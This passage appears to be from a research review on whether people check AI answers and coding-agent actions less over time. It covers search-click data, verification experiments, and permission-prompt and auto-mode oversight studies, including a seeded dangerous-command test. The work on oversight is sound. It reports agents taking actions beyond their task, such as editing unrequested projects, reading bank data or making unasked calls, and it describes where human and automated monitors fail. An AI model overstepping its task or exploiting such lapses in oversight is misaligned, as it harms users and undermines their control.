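| Difficulty (0 to 1) | AI wrong | AI errors she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 0% |
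| 0.4 | 28% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 0% |

In an example from Huang and colleagues, a person doesn't check the easiest tasks because errors are rare. She doesn't check the hardest ones because checking takes a lot of effort and she would often fail at the task herself. Between these extremes, her checking first rises with difficulty and then falls. So someone can check less where errors are more common even when she knows the error rates exactly and pays full attention. But Huang and colleagues chose the functions in this example as an illustration, and with other functions checking could keep rising with difficulty.

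They also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 entirely right alone and 15 with AI help, while the AI alone got 14 right. From this they estimate that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. They present this as an illustration, and it is weak evidence of how people behave because the estimate depends on a difference of one case.

If workers skip checks because the firm bears most of the loss, telling them to be more careful may not help much, but changing their incentives might. In the model, if a reward covers a fifth of the cost of checking, the skill level at which a delegating worker starts to check falls by a fifth. But the firm can pay such a reward only if it can see whether workers check.

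### Checking plans and results

Some checking is hard to see because people do it differently as they gain experience. Suppose the bookkeeper has an AI agent match 240 bank transactions to her records, and 1% of the matches are wrong. As a beginner, she inspects every match, which takes an hour and finds all the errors, 2.4 on average. Later she compares only the final balance with the bank's, which takes 5 minutes, and spends another 10 minutes tracking down any difference. If 70% of errors change the balance, she catches 1.7 of them. Inspecting every match would catch the other 0.7 but take 45 minutes longer, which is over an hour for each extra error.

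Measured by the share of matches she inspects, her checking rate has fallen from 100% to almost nothing, but she still catches most of the errors. People who supervise coding agents may make a similar change, interrupting more often and examining plans more closely as they approve more of the individual steps.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models where human effort goes when people work with AI agents. It divides that effort into explaining what one wants, breaking the job into parts, checking the output and correcting errors. It defines novelty as the share of decisions in which the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. A niche query need not be novel in this sense, since a question about an obscure treaty can have a clear aim.

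In one simulation, 30% of decisions are novel, and explaining each of these takes one unit of effort. Per 100 decisions, a person with a weaker agent spends about 30 units on explaining, 5 on checking and 49 on correcting errors. With a stronger agent that can fix many of its own mistakes, she still spends 30 on explaining, but only 2 on checking and 4 on correcting. Most of her remaining effort goes into explaining what she wants, which fits the idea that experienced users move their attention to the plan.

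But Liang assumes that the person corrects every error the agent does not fix itself, even after cutting her checking by more than half. The simulation therefore cannot show whether checking less lets more errors through.

How much human effort a job takes also depends on how easily a machine can check the output, for example by running tests on code. Under Liang's formula, a job with 80% novel decisions takes about 25 units of effort per 100 decisions if automatic checks cover 90% of what matters, and about 80 units if they cover 10%. With 10% novel decisions, the figures are about 5 and 16. A new algorithm with good tests can therefore need less human effort than its novelty suggests, while a product strategy needs a lot because nobody can test it automatically.

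Liang also explains why a better agent needs fewer checkpoints. If each step of a job has a 95% chance of being right, a 100-step job has only a 0.6% chance of being right throughout. A person who wants each stretch between checkpoints to have at least an 80% chance of being error-free must check every 4 steps if each step is 95% reliable. She can wait 22 steps at 99% reliability and 223 at 99.9%, so in the last case a 100-step job needs only a final check. This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that she knows how reliable the agent is.

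Checking results works well for bank transactions because the bank keeps an independent record. There is no such record to compare with an answer about how a treaty taxes a pension. Warning signs may not help much either. A bookkeeper who knows roughly what a client spends on rent will notice an odd figure, but she may not know what tax rate is normal under the treaty. So changing the form of checking protects people best on familiar work and on work with a clear test, and probably least on niche questions.

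How people check also affects what they learn. By checking the bank balance each month, the bookkeeper keeps seeing how well the agent is doing, but she can't learn from approving a sensible plan whether the agent carried it out correctly. Liang points out that a fully trusted agent would need almost no checking, but that the experience needed to work out how far to trust an agent grows in proportion to the size of the job.

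### How a sensible user can stop learning

The economic rule depends on what the user believes about the error rate, and a user who stops checking may stop learning what that rate is.

Suppose the bookkeeper has no idea at first how often the chatbot is wrong. She treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a Beta(1,1) prior. Her estimate then follows a simple formula:

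believed error rate = (errors found + 1) ÷ (answers checked + 2)

As before, an error wastes 30 minutes, and a check takes 1 minute and exposes every error. She should therefore check for as long as her estimate of the chance of an error is above 1/30. It starts at 1/2, so she checks her first answer. After 28 checked answers, all correct, it is exactly 1/30, and a check saves, on average, as much time as it takes. After 29 it is 1/31, so she stops.

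This is reasonable if her questions stay the same. If 2% of routine answers are wrong, there is a 56% chance that the first 29 will all be right, and she is then correct to stop checking. But suppose she moves to questions on which 15% of the answers are wrong. She now loses an average of 4.5 minutes per unchecked answer to errors that a 1-minute check would have prevented. Because she isn't checking, she sees no errors, and her estimate of the error rate stays at 1/31 however many more questions she asks.

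The same thing can happen without any change in her questions. If 5% of the answers are wrong from the beginning, she should check all of them. But there is a 23% chance that the first 29 will all be right, and then she stops checking and never finds out that she was lucky.

The rule goes wrong here because it counts only the error that a check might catch today, not what she might learn from checking. Occasional random checks would help. Checking one answer in 20 would take her an average of 3 seconds per answer. After she moved to the harder questions, she would find her first error after about 133 answers on average, and that error would almost always raise her estimate enough to make her resume checking every answer. Checking one in five would take 12 seconds per answer, and she would find the first error after about 33 answers.

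The higher the stakes, the more evidence she needs before she stops checking. If an error would lose her 50 hours, she would need 2,999 correct answers in a row instead of 29. People sometimes settle for much less evidence, even when a mistake could kill someone. Aerossurance describes a near miss close to Doncaster in 2015. Railway workers had walked back from a site while trains were running, and because nothing happened that time, they assumed they could safely do the same after lunch.

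Defenders of the economic rule have two good replies to the bookkeeper's example. One is that some errors surface by themselves, as when a client complains, but there may be too few of these. Suppose a fifth of the errors on her new questions come to light immediately, and she counts every other unchecked answer as correct. She would then estimate an error rate of 3% instead of the true 15%, which is just below the 1 in 30 at which she would start checking again. A single complaint within the first 28 answers would still raise her estimate above that level, and the chance of at least one is 57%. She could also correct her estimate if she knew that four errors in five stay hidden, but she would probably have to check some answers to find that out.

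The other reply is that a careful user keeps a separate estimate for each subject. When the bookkeeper moves to the new questions, she resets her estimate to 1/2 and checks from the first answer. If 15% of the answers are wrong, there is about a 1% chance that she will ever stop checking. But this approach requires at least 29 checks in every new subject, even where the chatbot is almost always right, and someone who asks only a few questions about each subject will check every answer.

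Separate estimates also protect her only if she notices that the subject has changed. Filing dates and pension treaties are both tax topics, and if she treats them as one subject, she won't check the answers about treaties after getting 29 correct answers about dates.

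## Does checking fall in search and question answering?

People relied on search engines to choose their sources long before chatbots existed. *In Google We Trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked the eyes of college students as they used Google to answer questions. For some students, the researchers secretly swapped the first two results or reversed the order of all ten. The students still favoured links near the top of the page, even when the text beside a lower link was more relevant. They examined the results more closely when the ranking was bad, but succeeded less often than students who saw Google's own order.

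These students trusted the ranking but also responded to signs that it was failing. The experiment covered a single session, so it cannot show whether their trust had grown with use. Search also gave them some protection, because they usually had to open a page to get an answer and could see who had written it. A chatbot or an AI summary gives the answer directly, so opening a page becomes an extra step.

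### How often people open the sources

People rarely click the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. For the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, Chapekis and Lieb (2025) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a source inside it in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

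These are observed clicks, so they are better evidence than what people report about themselves. But the searches with summaries differ from those without, because Google tends to show summaries for longer queries and full questions, some of which have one-line answers that hardly anyone would check. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking, since people may open a page to read more, or check an answer with a second search. The data cover only one month of browsing, so they can't show whether checking has changed over time.

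People report much more clicking than Pew observed. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a nationally representative British study that the polling company Ipsos ran for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. In the study, 34% of people said they would click at least one media link on a Google page with an AI summary. The figure was 26% for ChatGPT and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like version of search. Ipsos measured stated intentions while Pew measured a share of visits, and the studies cover different countries, but the gap between 34% and Pew's 1% is hard to explain without some overstatement. Surveys of how often people check AI answers probably overstate it too.

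### When the answer is wrong

Skipping the sources can do harm only when the answer is wrong. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested that case. The researchers asked 90 people, recruited online, to choose vehicles for a delivery business. From each of five pairs of SUVs, people had to pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine. Others used an AI tool, running on OpenAI's 2022 model GPT-3.5, that answered in sentences without linking to sources. Everyone had to search at least once for each pair and could search up to ten times.

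The AI tool was generally reliable on the first four pairs. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and the tool tended to give that car's cargo space with the rear seats up when the task required the figure with them down.

| | Ordinary search | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per pair | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Searches per pair | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |

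While the AI tool's answers were right, it halved the time people needed without reducing their accuracy. On the fifth pair of vehicles, 27 of the 51 people who used the tool received a wrong answer. All 27 chose the wrong vehicle, and none of them asked again. The other 24 received accurate answers and all chose correctly.

Those 24 people avoided the error without having to catch it. Eleven of them made four or more searches, probably because they looked up one measurement at a time, and the tool gave them accurate figures. Most of the people who made a single search and were misled had pasted the whole question into the search box. The way people ask can therefore affect how often the answer is wrong, as well as how likely they are to notice. Over the first three pairs, people with the AI tool also put more into each query, moving towards the kind of query on which the tool would fail,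 so the mismatch appeared on a small scale within a single session.

The experiment does not show that four good answers made people careless, because everyone saw the faulty answer last. A group that saw it first might have accepted it just as readily. People also received a flat fee, so a second search would have taken time and earned them nothing. By the economic rule for checking, they had little reason to make one. But the people with ordinary search received the same fee and still got 93% right on the fifth pair. They could do this without being more conscientious, because ordinary search took them through the sources anyway.

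In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would make people check. All 120 participants used an AI tool, this time for three pairs, and the last pair was again the difficult one. The tool ran on the older GPT-3 because the researchers needed the probability the model assigned to each number it wrote. One group saw plain text. A second group saw numbers in red if their probability was 50% or less, and a third saw those in red and the rest in green.

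On the last pair, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who saw both colours. The improvement came largely from extra searches. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at people who began by asking the tool to compare both vehicles on both measurements. With highlighting, 5 of 24 then asked a useful follow-up question on the second pair, where the tool was mostly right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, where it was mostly wrong. Without highlighting, only 2 of 19 did so on either pair.

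The highlighting therefore led people to check more where errors were more likely. It did not clearly change how reliable they thought the tool was, with average ratings between 3.8 and 4.1 out of 5 in all three groups. But the researchers had made checking unusually effective by giving the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair. Anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake. Even then, more than 40% of people who saw the highlighting chose the wrong vehicle. The value of highlighting as a remedy also depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

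### Checking as a stable habit

In both views from the previous sections, checking responds to experience. In the first, people check less as their trust grows. In the second, they adjust their checking to the error rate and the effort a check takes. A third view is that checking is mainly a stable habit. On this view, some people check nearly everything and others nearly nothing, and the particular answer makes little difference.

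The best evidence for this view comes from Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones, in random order. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search, and people could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited, so the study did not rely on people's memory of what they had checked.

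Eighty-two people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor of whether a person opened a non-AI page. In the statistical model, someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about a fifteenth of the odds of doing so that an otherwise similar person of average trust had. The odds rose by about half when a person rated a question as one standard deviation harder for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was actually wrong made no detectable difference. By a standard approximation, about 90% of the model's unexplained variation was between people, and practically none was between questions.

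This supports the stable-habit view, but the design favoured that result in two ways. First, all six questions were hard. The researchers wrote five of them after finding that newer models could answer most of the questions they had planned to use. Someone who checks hard questions and skips easy ones would have checked all six and looked like a person who always checks. The experiment needed some plainly easy questions to tell these two kinds of people apart.

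Second, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task. They treated it as a general attitude that people already had, and the survey did ask about chatbots in general. But people who checked could have found out that half the answers were wrong, so checking may have caused some of the distrust that seems to explain why they checked. The difficulty ratings have the same problem, because people gave them after answering each question. Someone who had just read three websites that disagreed might well decide that the question was hard for a chatbot.

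People's accounts of their checking also differ from their behaviour. When asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 people varied in whether they opened non-AI pages, so at least 61 of those 115 either opened them every time or never did. They may have judged that all six answers needed the same treatment, or they may have checked less selectively than they said.

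Participants in the experiment checked more than Pew's panel, which clicked a source in the summary in 1% of visits. But they had just completed a tutorial that showed them the search button, they knew that an extension was recording their browsing, and they earned £0.10 for each correct answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people differ in how much they check than of how much they check in ordinary life.

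Opening more pages did not make people more accurate. Websites disagree on the answers to the questions used. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, and the chatbot wrongly answered Asian elephants. Bottlenose dolphins passed the test in 2001 and Asian elephants in 2006, but the elephant study is more famous and is described as the first on many pages, so someone checking the chatbot's answer could easily find a page that supported it. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted those tools more than usual, so the tools themselves may not have helped.

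How well people check matters in other tasks too. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who took an AI's advice wrote more detailed responses but did not check the output thoroughly and missed key information. Yazan and colleagues found that a friendly chatbot, which used emojis and enthusiastic phrases, made people agree with wrong answers more often but did not change how often they checked.

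Undetected errors can increase even if checking is a stable habit. Suppose half of users check every answer and catch every error, while the other half never check. Those who never check would accept 5.6 errors per 100 answers with the bookkeeper's early mix of questions and 11.0 with her later mix. The average across all users would rise from 2.8 to 5.5, and all the undetected errors would be among the users who never check.

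The overall checking rate could also fall without anyone changing how often they check. If users who never check ask ten questions for every one asked by users who always check, then users check one answer in 11. If the first group doubles its use, that falls to one in 21. A company that saw this in its records might wrongly conclude that its users were becoming complacent.

The highlighting experiment suggests that checking habits can change. Many people who would probably have accepted an answer in plain text searched again when its numbers were red. The chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment gave no such signal, and its right and wrong answers were similar in structure and length. A reasonable reading of both experiments is that people fall back on habit when an answer gives them no clear reason to check it or leave it unchecked.

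### Frequent and occasional users

In the British study for publishers, people more familiar with Google's AI Mode seem to check its answers less. About a quarter of those who used it around once a month stopped at its answer, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves concludes that habitual use causes people to stop there more often.

The figures compare different people, so they cannot establish this. Stable habits can produce the same numbers. Suppose that 30% of people always stop at the AI's answer and the rest never do. Those who stop there save more time, so suppose 40% of them become daily users of AI Mode, compared with 26% of the others, and everyone else uses it monthly. Then about 40% of daily users and 26% of monthly users stop at the answer, even though no one's habits have changed. These shares are invented, but they show that a modest difference between the groups in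 how many become daily users would be enough to produce the gap.

Frequency of use is also different from how long someone has used the tool. Someone may have used AI Mode every day for a week or once a month for a year. "Stopping" includes both people who accept what they read and people who ask a follow-up question inside the tool, which can be a weak kind of check.

Other results in the same study suggest that familiarity does not always reduce checking. People between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties were the most likely to use AI, but also the most likely to feel they needed to click a link. A fifth of them said they definitely would, compared with 15% of those aged 18 to 24 and 8% of those aged 55 or over. This also compares different people, and younger adults may have learned to look for sources while growing up with search engines.

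The relation between trust and clicking was not linear either. About a third of users felt no need to click when they completely trusted the source behind an answer, and about the same share felt no need when they completely distrusted it. This may be because people who distrust a source ignore the answer instead of checking it. Distrust would then keep them from accepting an error, but it would not make them check more often.

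Frequent users seem to trust chatbots more. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between frequency of use and trust was 0.33. But people who trust chatbots have more reason to use them, so this correlation could arise even if use had no effect on trust. The researchers left frequency of use out of their models of checking because it overlapped with trust, so they did not report whether frequent users check less.

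### Following the same people

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to distinguish a change in habits from a difference between users. In Yazan and colleagues' single-session study, people were no less likely to open non-AI pages on later questions than on earlier ones. By contrast, people who approve a coding agent's commands may scrutinize them less as a session goes on. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study did send the chatbot fewer messages over the session, which the researchers attributed to tiredness. But most people finished within about half an hour and never learned which answers were right, so we can infer little from the study about how months of apparently good answers would affect checking.

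Longer studies have mainly recorded what people think of AI. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful over successive sessions, whichever version they used. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times over six months. The average rating of AI's reliability on an eight-point scale rose from 4.1 in the first survey to 5.0 in the second, and was 4.9 in the third. Each survey had only 21 to 36 respondents, so a change in who answered could explain part of the rise. If the pattern is real, trust grows early and then levels off, and any fall in checking that depends on trust might also happen early and then stop.

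People's reliance on AI can also rise while their enthusiasm for it falls. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while both their positive and their negative attitudes towards AI weakened.

The largest of these studies is *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, Germany. It surveyed American users six times over ten months, starting in late 2024. A summary from the podcast network WRKdefined reports a different kind of decline in reliance, with people becoming less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The decline was largest for personally meaningful activities, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. According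 to the summary, this suggests that people were learning what AI is good for, not simply getting used to it.

This counts against the idea that familiarity always increases reliance. It is weaker evidence about checking, because the surveys measured which tasks people were willing to hand over, not what they did with the output. Someone may stop using a chatbot for letters to friends and still paste its text into a work report without reading it closely. They might even check less on average if they stopped using it for the tasks where they trusted it least. The number of respondents also fell from 1,007 in the first survey to 434 in the sixth, and those who stayed may differ from those who left.

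Bauer and colleagues came closer to observing what the hypothesis predicts, because they followed how the same people responded to wrong outputs. According to *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026), they had people make repeated decisions with a system that offered predictions. People followed the predictions more and more often and became less likely to override the wrong ones, so more errors went undetected. When the researchers took the system away, these people performed worse than a group that had never had it. People may have overridden fewer predictions because they examined them less or because they had become worse at judging them. The result also may not carry over to chatbots, since the system made predictions rather than answering questions in words.

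In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people made 30 decisions each. Their belief in the AI's accuracy carried over from one task to the next and influenced whether they relied on it. So people do not seem to judge the AI afresh for each kind of task, as a careful user would. Participants could only accept the AI's output or act on their own, without the option of checking first, so the experiment measured reliance rather than checking.

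People may also get worse at recognising errors even if they keep checking. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 2025), 67 people took part over four weeks, judging whether news headlines with images were real or fake. They discussed their judgements with an AI system and also judged new items without help. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15.3%.

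The study followed the same people and measured what they could do, which is better evidence than their opinions, but it did not measure how often they chose to check. Its result matters most for the detection rate, because checking often ends with deciding whether a source is believable. If regular help from AI weakens that judgement, someone who opens the sources for every answer could still accept more errors over time.

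## Does checking fall when people supervise coding agents?

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work. If a developer asks one to add discount codes to an online shop, the agent finds the relevant files, rewrites them, runs tests and tries again if a test fails. Before some of these steps, it shows a permission prompt, a message that lets the developer allow or refuse a specific action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, users see a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions instead.

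Developers can therefore check an agent's actions as well as its code, and sometimes a plan it proposes before starting. These checks can't replace one another. For example, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code. Approval prompts also give AI companies a record of what people decided about each action, but the record doesn't show whether they read the prompt first.

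### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

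The rise in automatic approval looks like lost vigilance, as if people stop checking individual actions after hundreds of uneventful sessions. Anthropic interprets it as a change of method, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Some developers do want to work this way. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper about adjusting an agent's freedom, surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones.

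The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active monitoring than it seems. A user who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one, so she has less need to interrupt. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all interruptions happened in sessions without approvals and all sessions had the same number of turns. Within those sessions, new users would interrupt 25% of turns and experienced users about 22%. The overall rate would then have risen only because more sessions ran without approvals.

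Neither figure measures how many errors people caught. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions. They also interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much, or because they already had enough help. Suppose the 32% applies to new and experienced users alike, and users catch one error in each of these interruptions. New users then catch 1.6 errors per 100 turns and experienced users 2.9. If the agent makes 4 errors per 100 turns for everyone, new users catch 40% of them and experienced users 72%. But if experienced users set harder tasks, on which the agent makes 10 errors per 100 turns, they catch only 29%. These error rates are invented, but they show that Anthropic's figures are compatible with either better or worse oversight by experienced users.

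The experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have disliked approval prompts from the start. Manual approval was also the default for new users, and some may have taken time to change the setting. A 2026 survey, *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, found that people who used agents more were more inclined to trust the agent over themselves, but it too compared different people rather than following the same people over time.

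Anthropic's data on agents that other companies build with its models bear more directly on whether people check less where errors are more likely. A person was involved in some way in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. This could mean that people check less on harder tasks, or that approving each step becomes impractical on a long job and people review the result instead. In Claude Code, however, users interrupted more often on complex tasks, so by that measure human involvement rose with difficulty.

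Less involvement can also be sensible when the agent succeeds more often. Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from AI agents during a seven-month period in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

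Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, arguing that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. This argument is weak, because by the economic rule, expecting fewer errors justifies checking less. Better code would also attract fewer comments. Companies updated the main agents during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out.

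The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date, and found that experience mattered more. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so this is hard to establish. The study is good evidence that the same people approve more and comment less after months of reviewing agents' work, but it cannot show whether more faulty code got through.

### One dangerous command

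Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether 1,053 paid professional testers would catch a seeded error. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

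Only 13.6% of testers refused the command, while the automated check in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those that it allowed. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. Willison, who blogs about software and AI, agrees that constant approvals tire people out but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

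Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their attention may have faded as harmless prompts accumulated, but that would explain only a small part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The early and late figures also come from different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Even if testers did become less careful during a session, that doesn't show what happens over months. People might become even more careless, or a serious mistake might make them more careful.

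Testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own projects. That probably made them less careful, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

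Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

The 13.6% combines the checking rate with the detection rate. Some testers may have approved the command without reading it, and others may have read it without seeing the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found both problems in reports of agents mishandling files. Users' review played a part in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

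People did much better in an experiment with clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went too far. They saw few prompts, each describing the action in plain words, and more than a third of the prompts were for actions they should have refused. Any of these differences could explain why Yan's participants refused more than Anthropic's testers.

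Fewer prompts alone may not be enough for people to catch actions that go beyond the task. Another group in Yan's experiment set general rules in advance and then saw only 11 prompts on average, but blocked about 40% of those actions.

Some approvals may not have been mistakes from the user's point of view. Among those who approved every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for this call, but many people might welcome it. Yan therefore distinguishes what a task authorises from what a user prefers. This distinction also matters for interpreting refusals.

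### Plans and permission prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. If so, they may be checking where it matters more, because one plan shapes everything that follows, while most of the dozens of commands they let through are harmless.

But the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users catch. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, users who reject 3% of commands would reject 30 of those 1,000 and could still approve the dangerous one. A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave the approval rate as 93% in March, and by August it was 97%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed better actions, or the people who still saw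 prompts may have changed.

The share of plans that users reject also doesn't show how many faulty plans they catch. Suppose 20 of every 100 plans contain a serious fault and users reject 39. They might reject all 20 faulty plans and 19 sound ones. Or they might reject plans for reasons unrelated to the faults, in which case they would reject about 8 faulty plans and approve the other 12. The tester experiment shows how often people stop a dangerous command, but Anthropic reports no similar experiment with faulty plans.

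Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers why they intervene in an agent's work, and their answers suggest why developers might reject a plan. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

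Some plan rejections reflect preferences. A developer may reject a sound plan because she would rather use a different software library, or because reading it helped her realise what she wanted. But a plan based on a misunderstanding of her request is wrong in a way that matters, and she is better placed than anyone to notice. Rejecting plans therefore probably catches many misunderstandings of what the user wants, but is less likely to catch false technical assumptions, especially on subjects the user doesn't know well.

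A good plan also doesn't guarantee good actions. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said they gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed other projects too.

### How people decide when to pay attention

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. They paid more attention when the stakes were high, and less when they were in a hurry, uninterested in the task or confident in the AI. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another read little of what a coding agent was doing unless something wasn't working.

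Some people had deliberately chosen to check less. One knew they were checking too little and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others noticed only afterwards. One user was shocked to find that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, and started verifying again.

People in these interviews adjusted their checking to how much an error would matter and how likely they thought one was, the two factors in the economic rule for checking. They usually knew how much an error would matter, but they judged its likelihood mainly from past success and visible failures, neither of which would warn them about a hidden error in a new kind of task.

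Larger surveys had similar results. Salerno and colleagues found that 77% of practitioners say they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, while 34% say they have become less careful about permission requests over time. Wu and colleagues found less evidence that people direct their attention well. For most kinds of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

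Developers who checked code carefully were not clearly more careful about checking actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they did not report using more safeguards. This counts against the view that experienced users simply move their checks elsewhere, although the data are self-reported.

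Dissanayake and colleagues then observed 36 people completing six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. In one, a billing function ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants made at least one check beyond the required tests in 65 of 71 cases (about 92%), but those checks led to a repair in only 28 of the 65 (about 43%). Many of the checks were too general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 79% of the cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

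Seeing an obvious failure seemed to make participants more likely to fix a hidden defect, but only briefly. They fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the very next task, but in 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence that scrutiny fades so quickly.

Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. They made extra checks about as often as before, but recognised more of the defects. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement, and feedback on missed errors may also have helped.

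Programming skill also mattered. Beginners in Python, the language used in the tasks, fixed 17% of the hidden defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds more widely, a developer could use an agent for years without getting better at finding its hidden errors.

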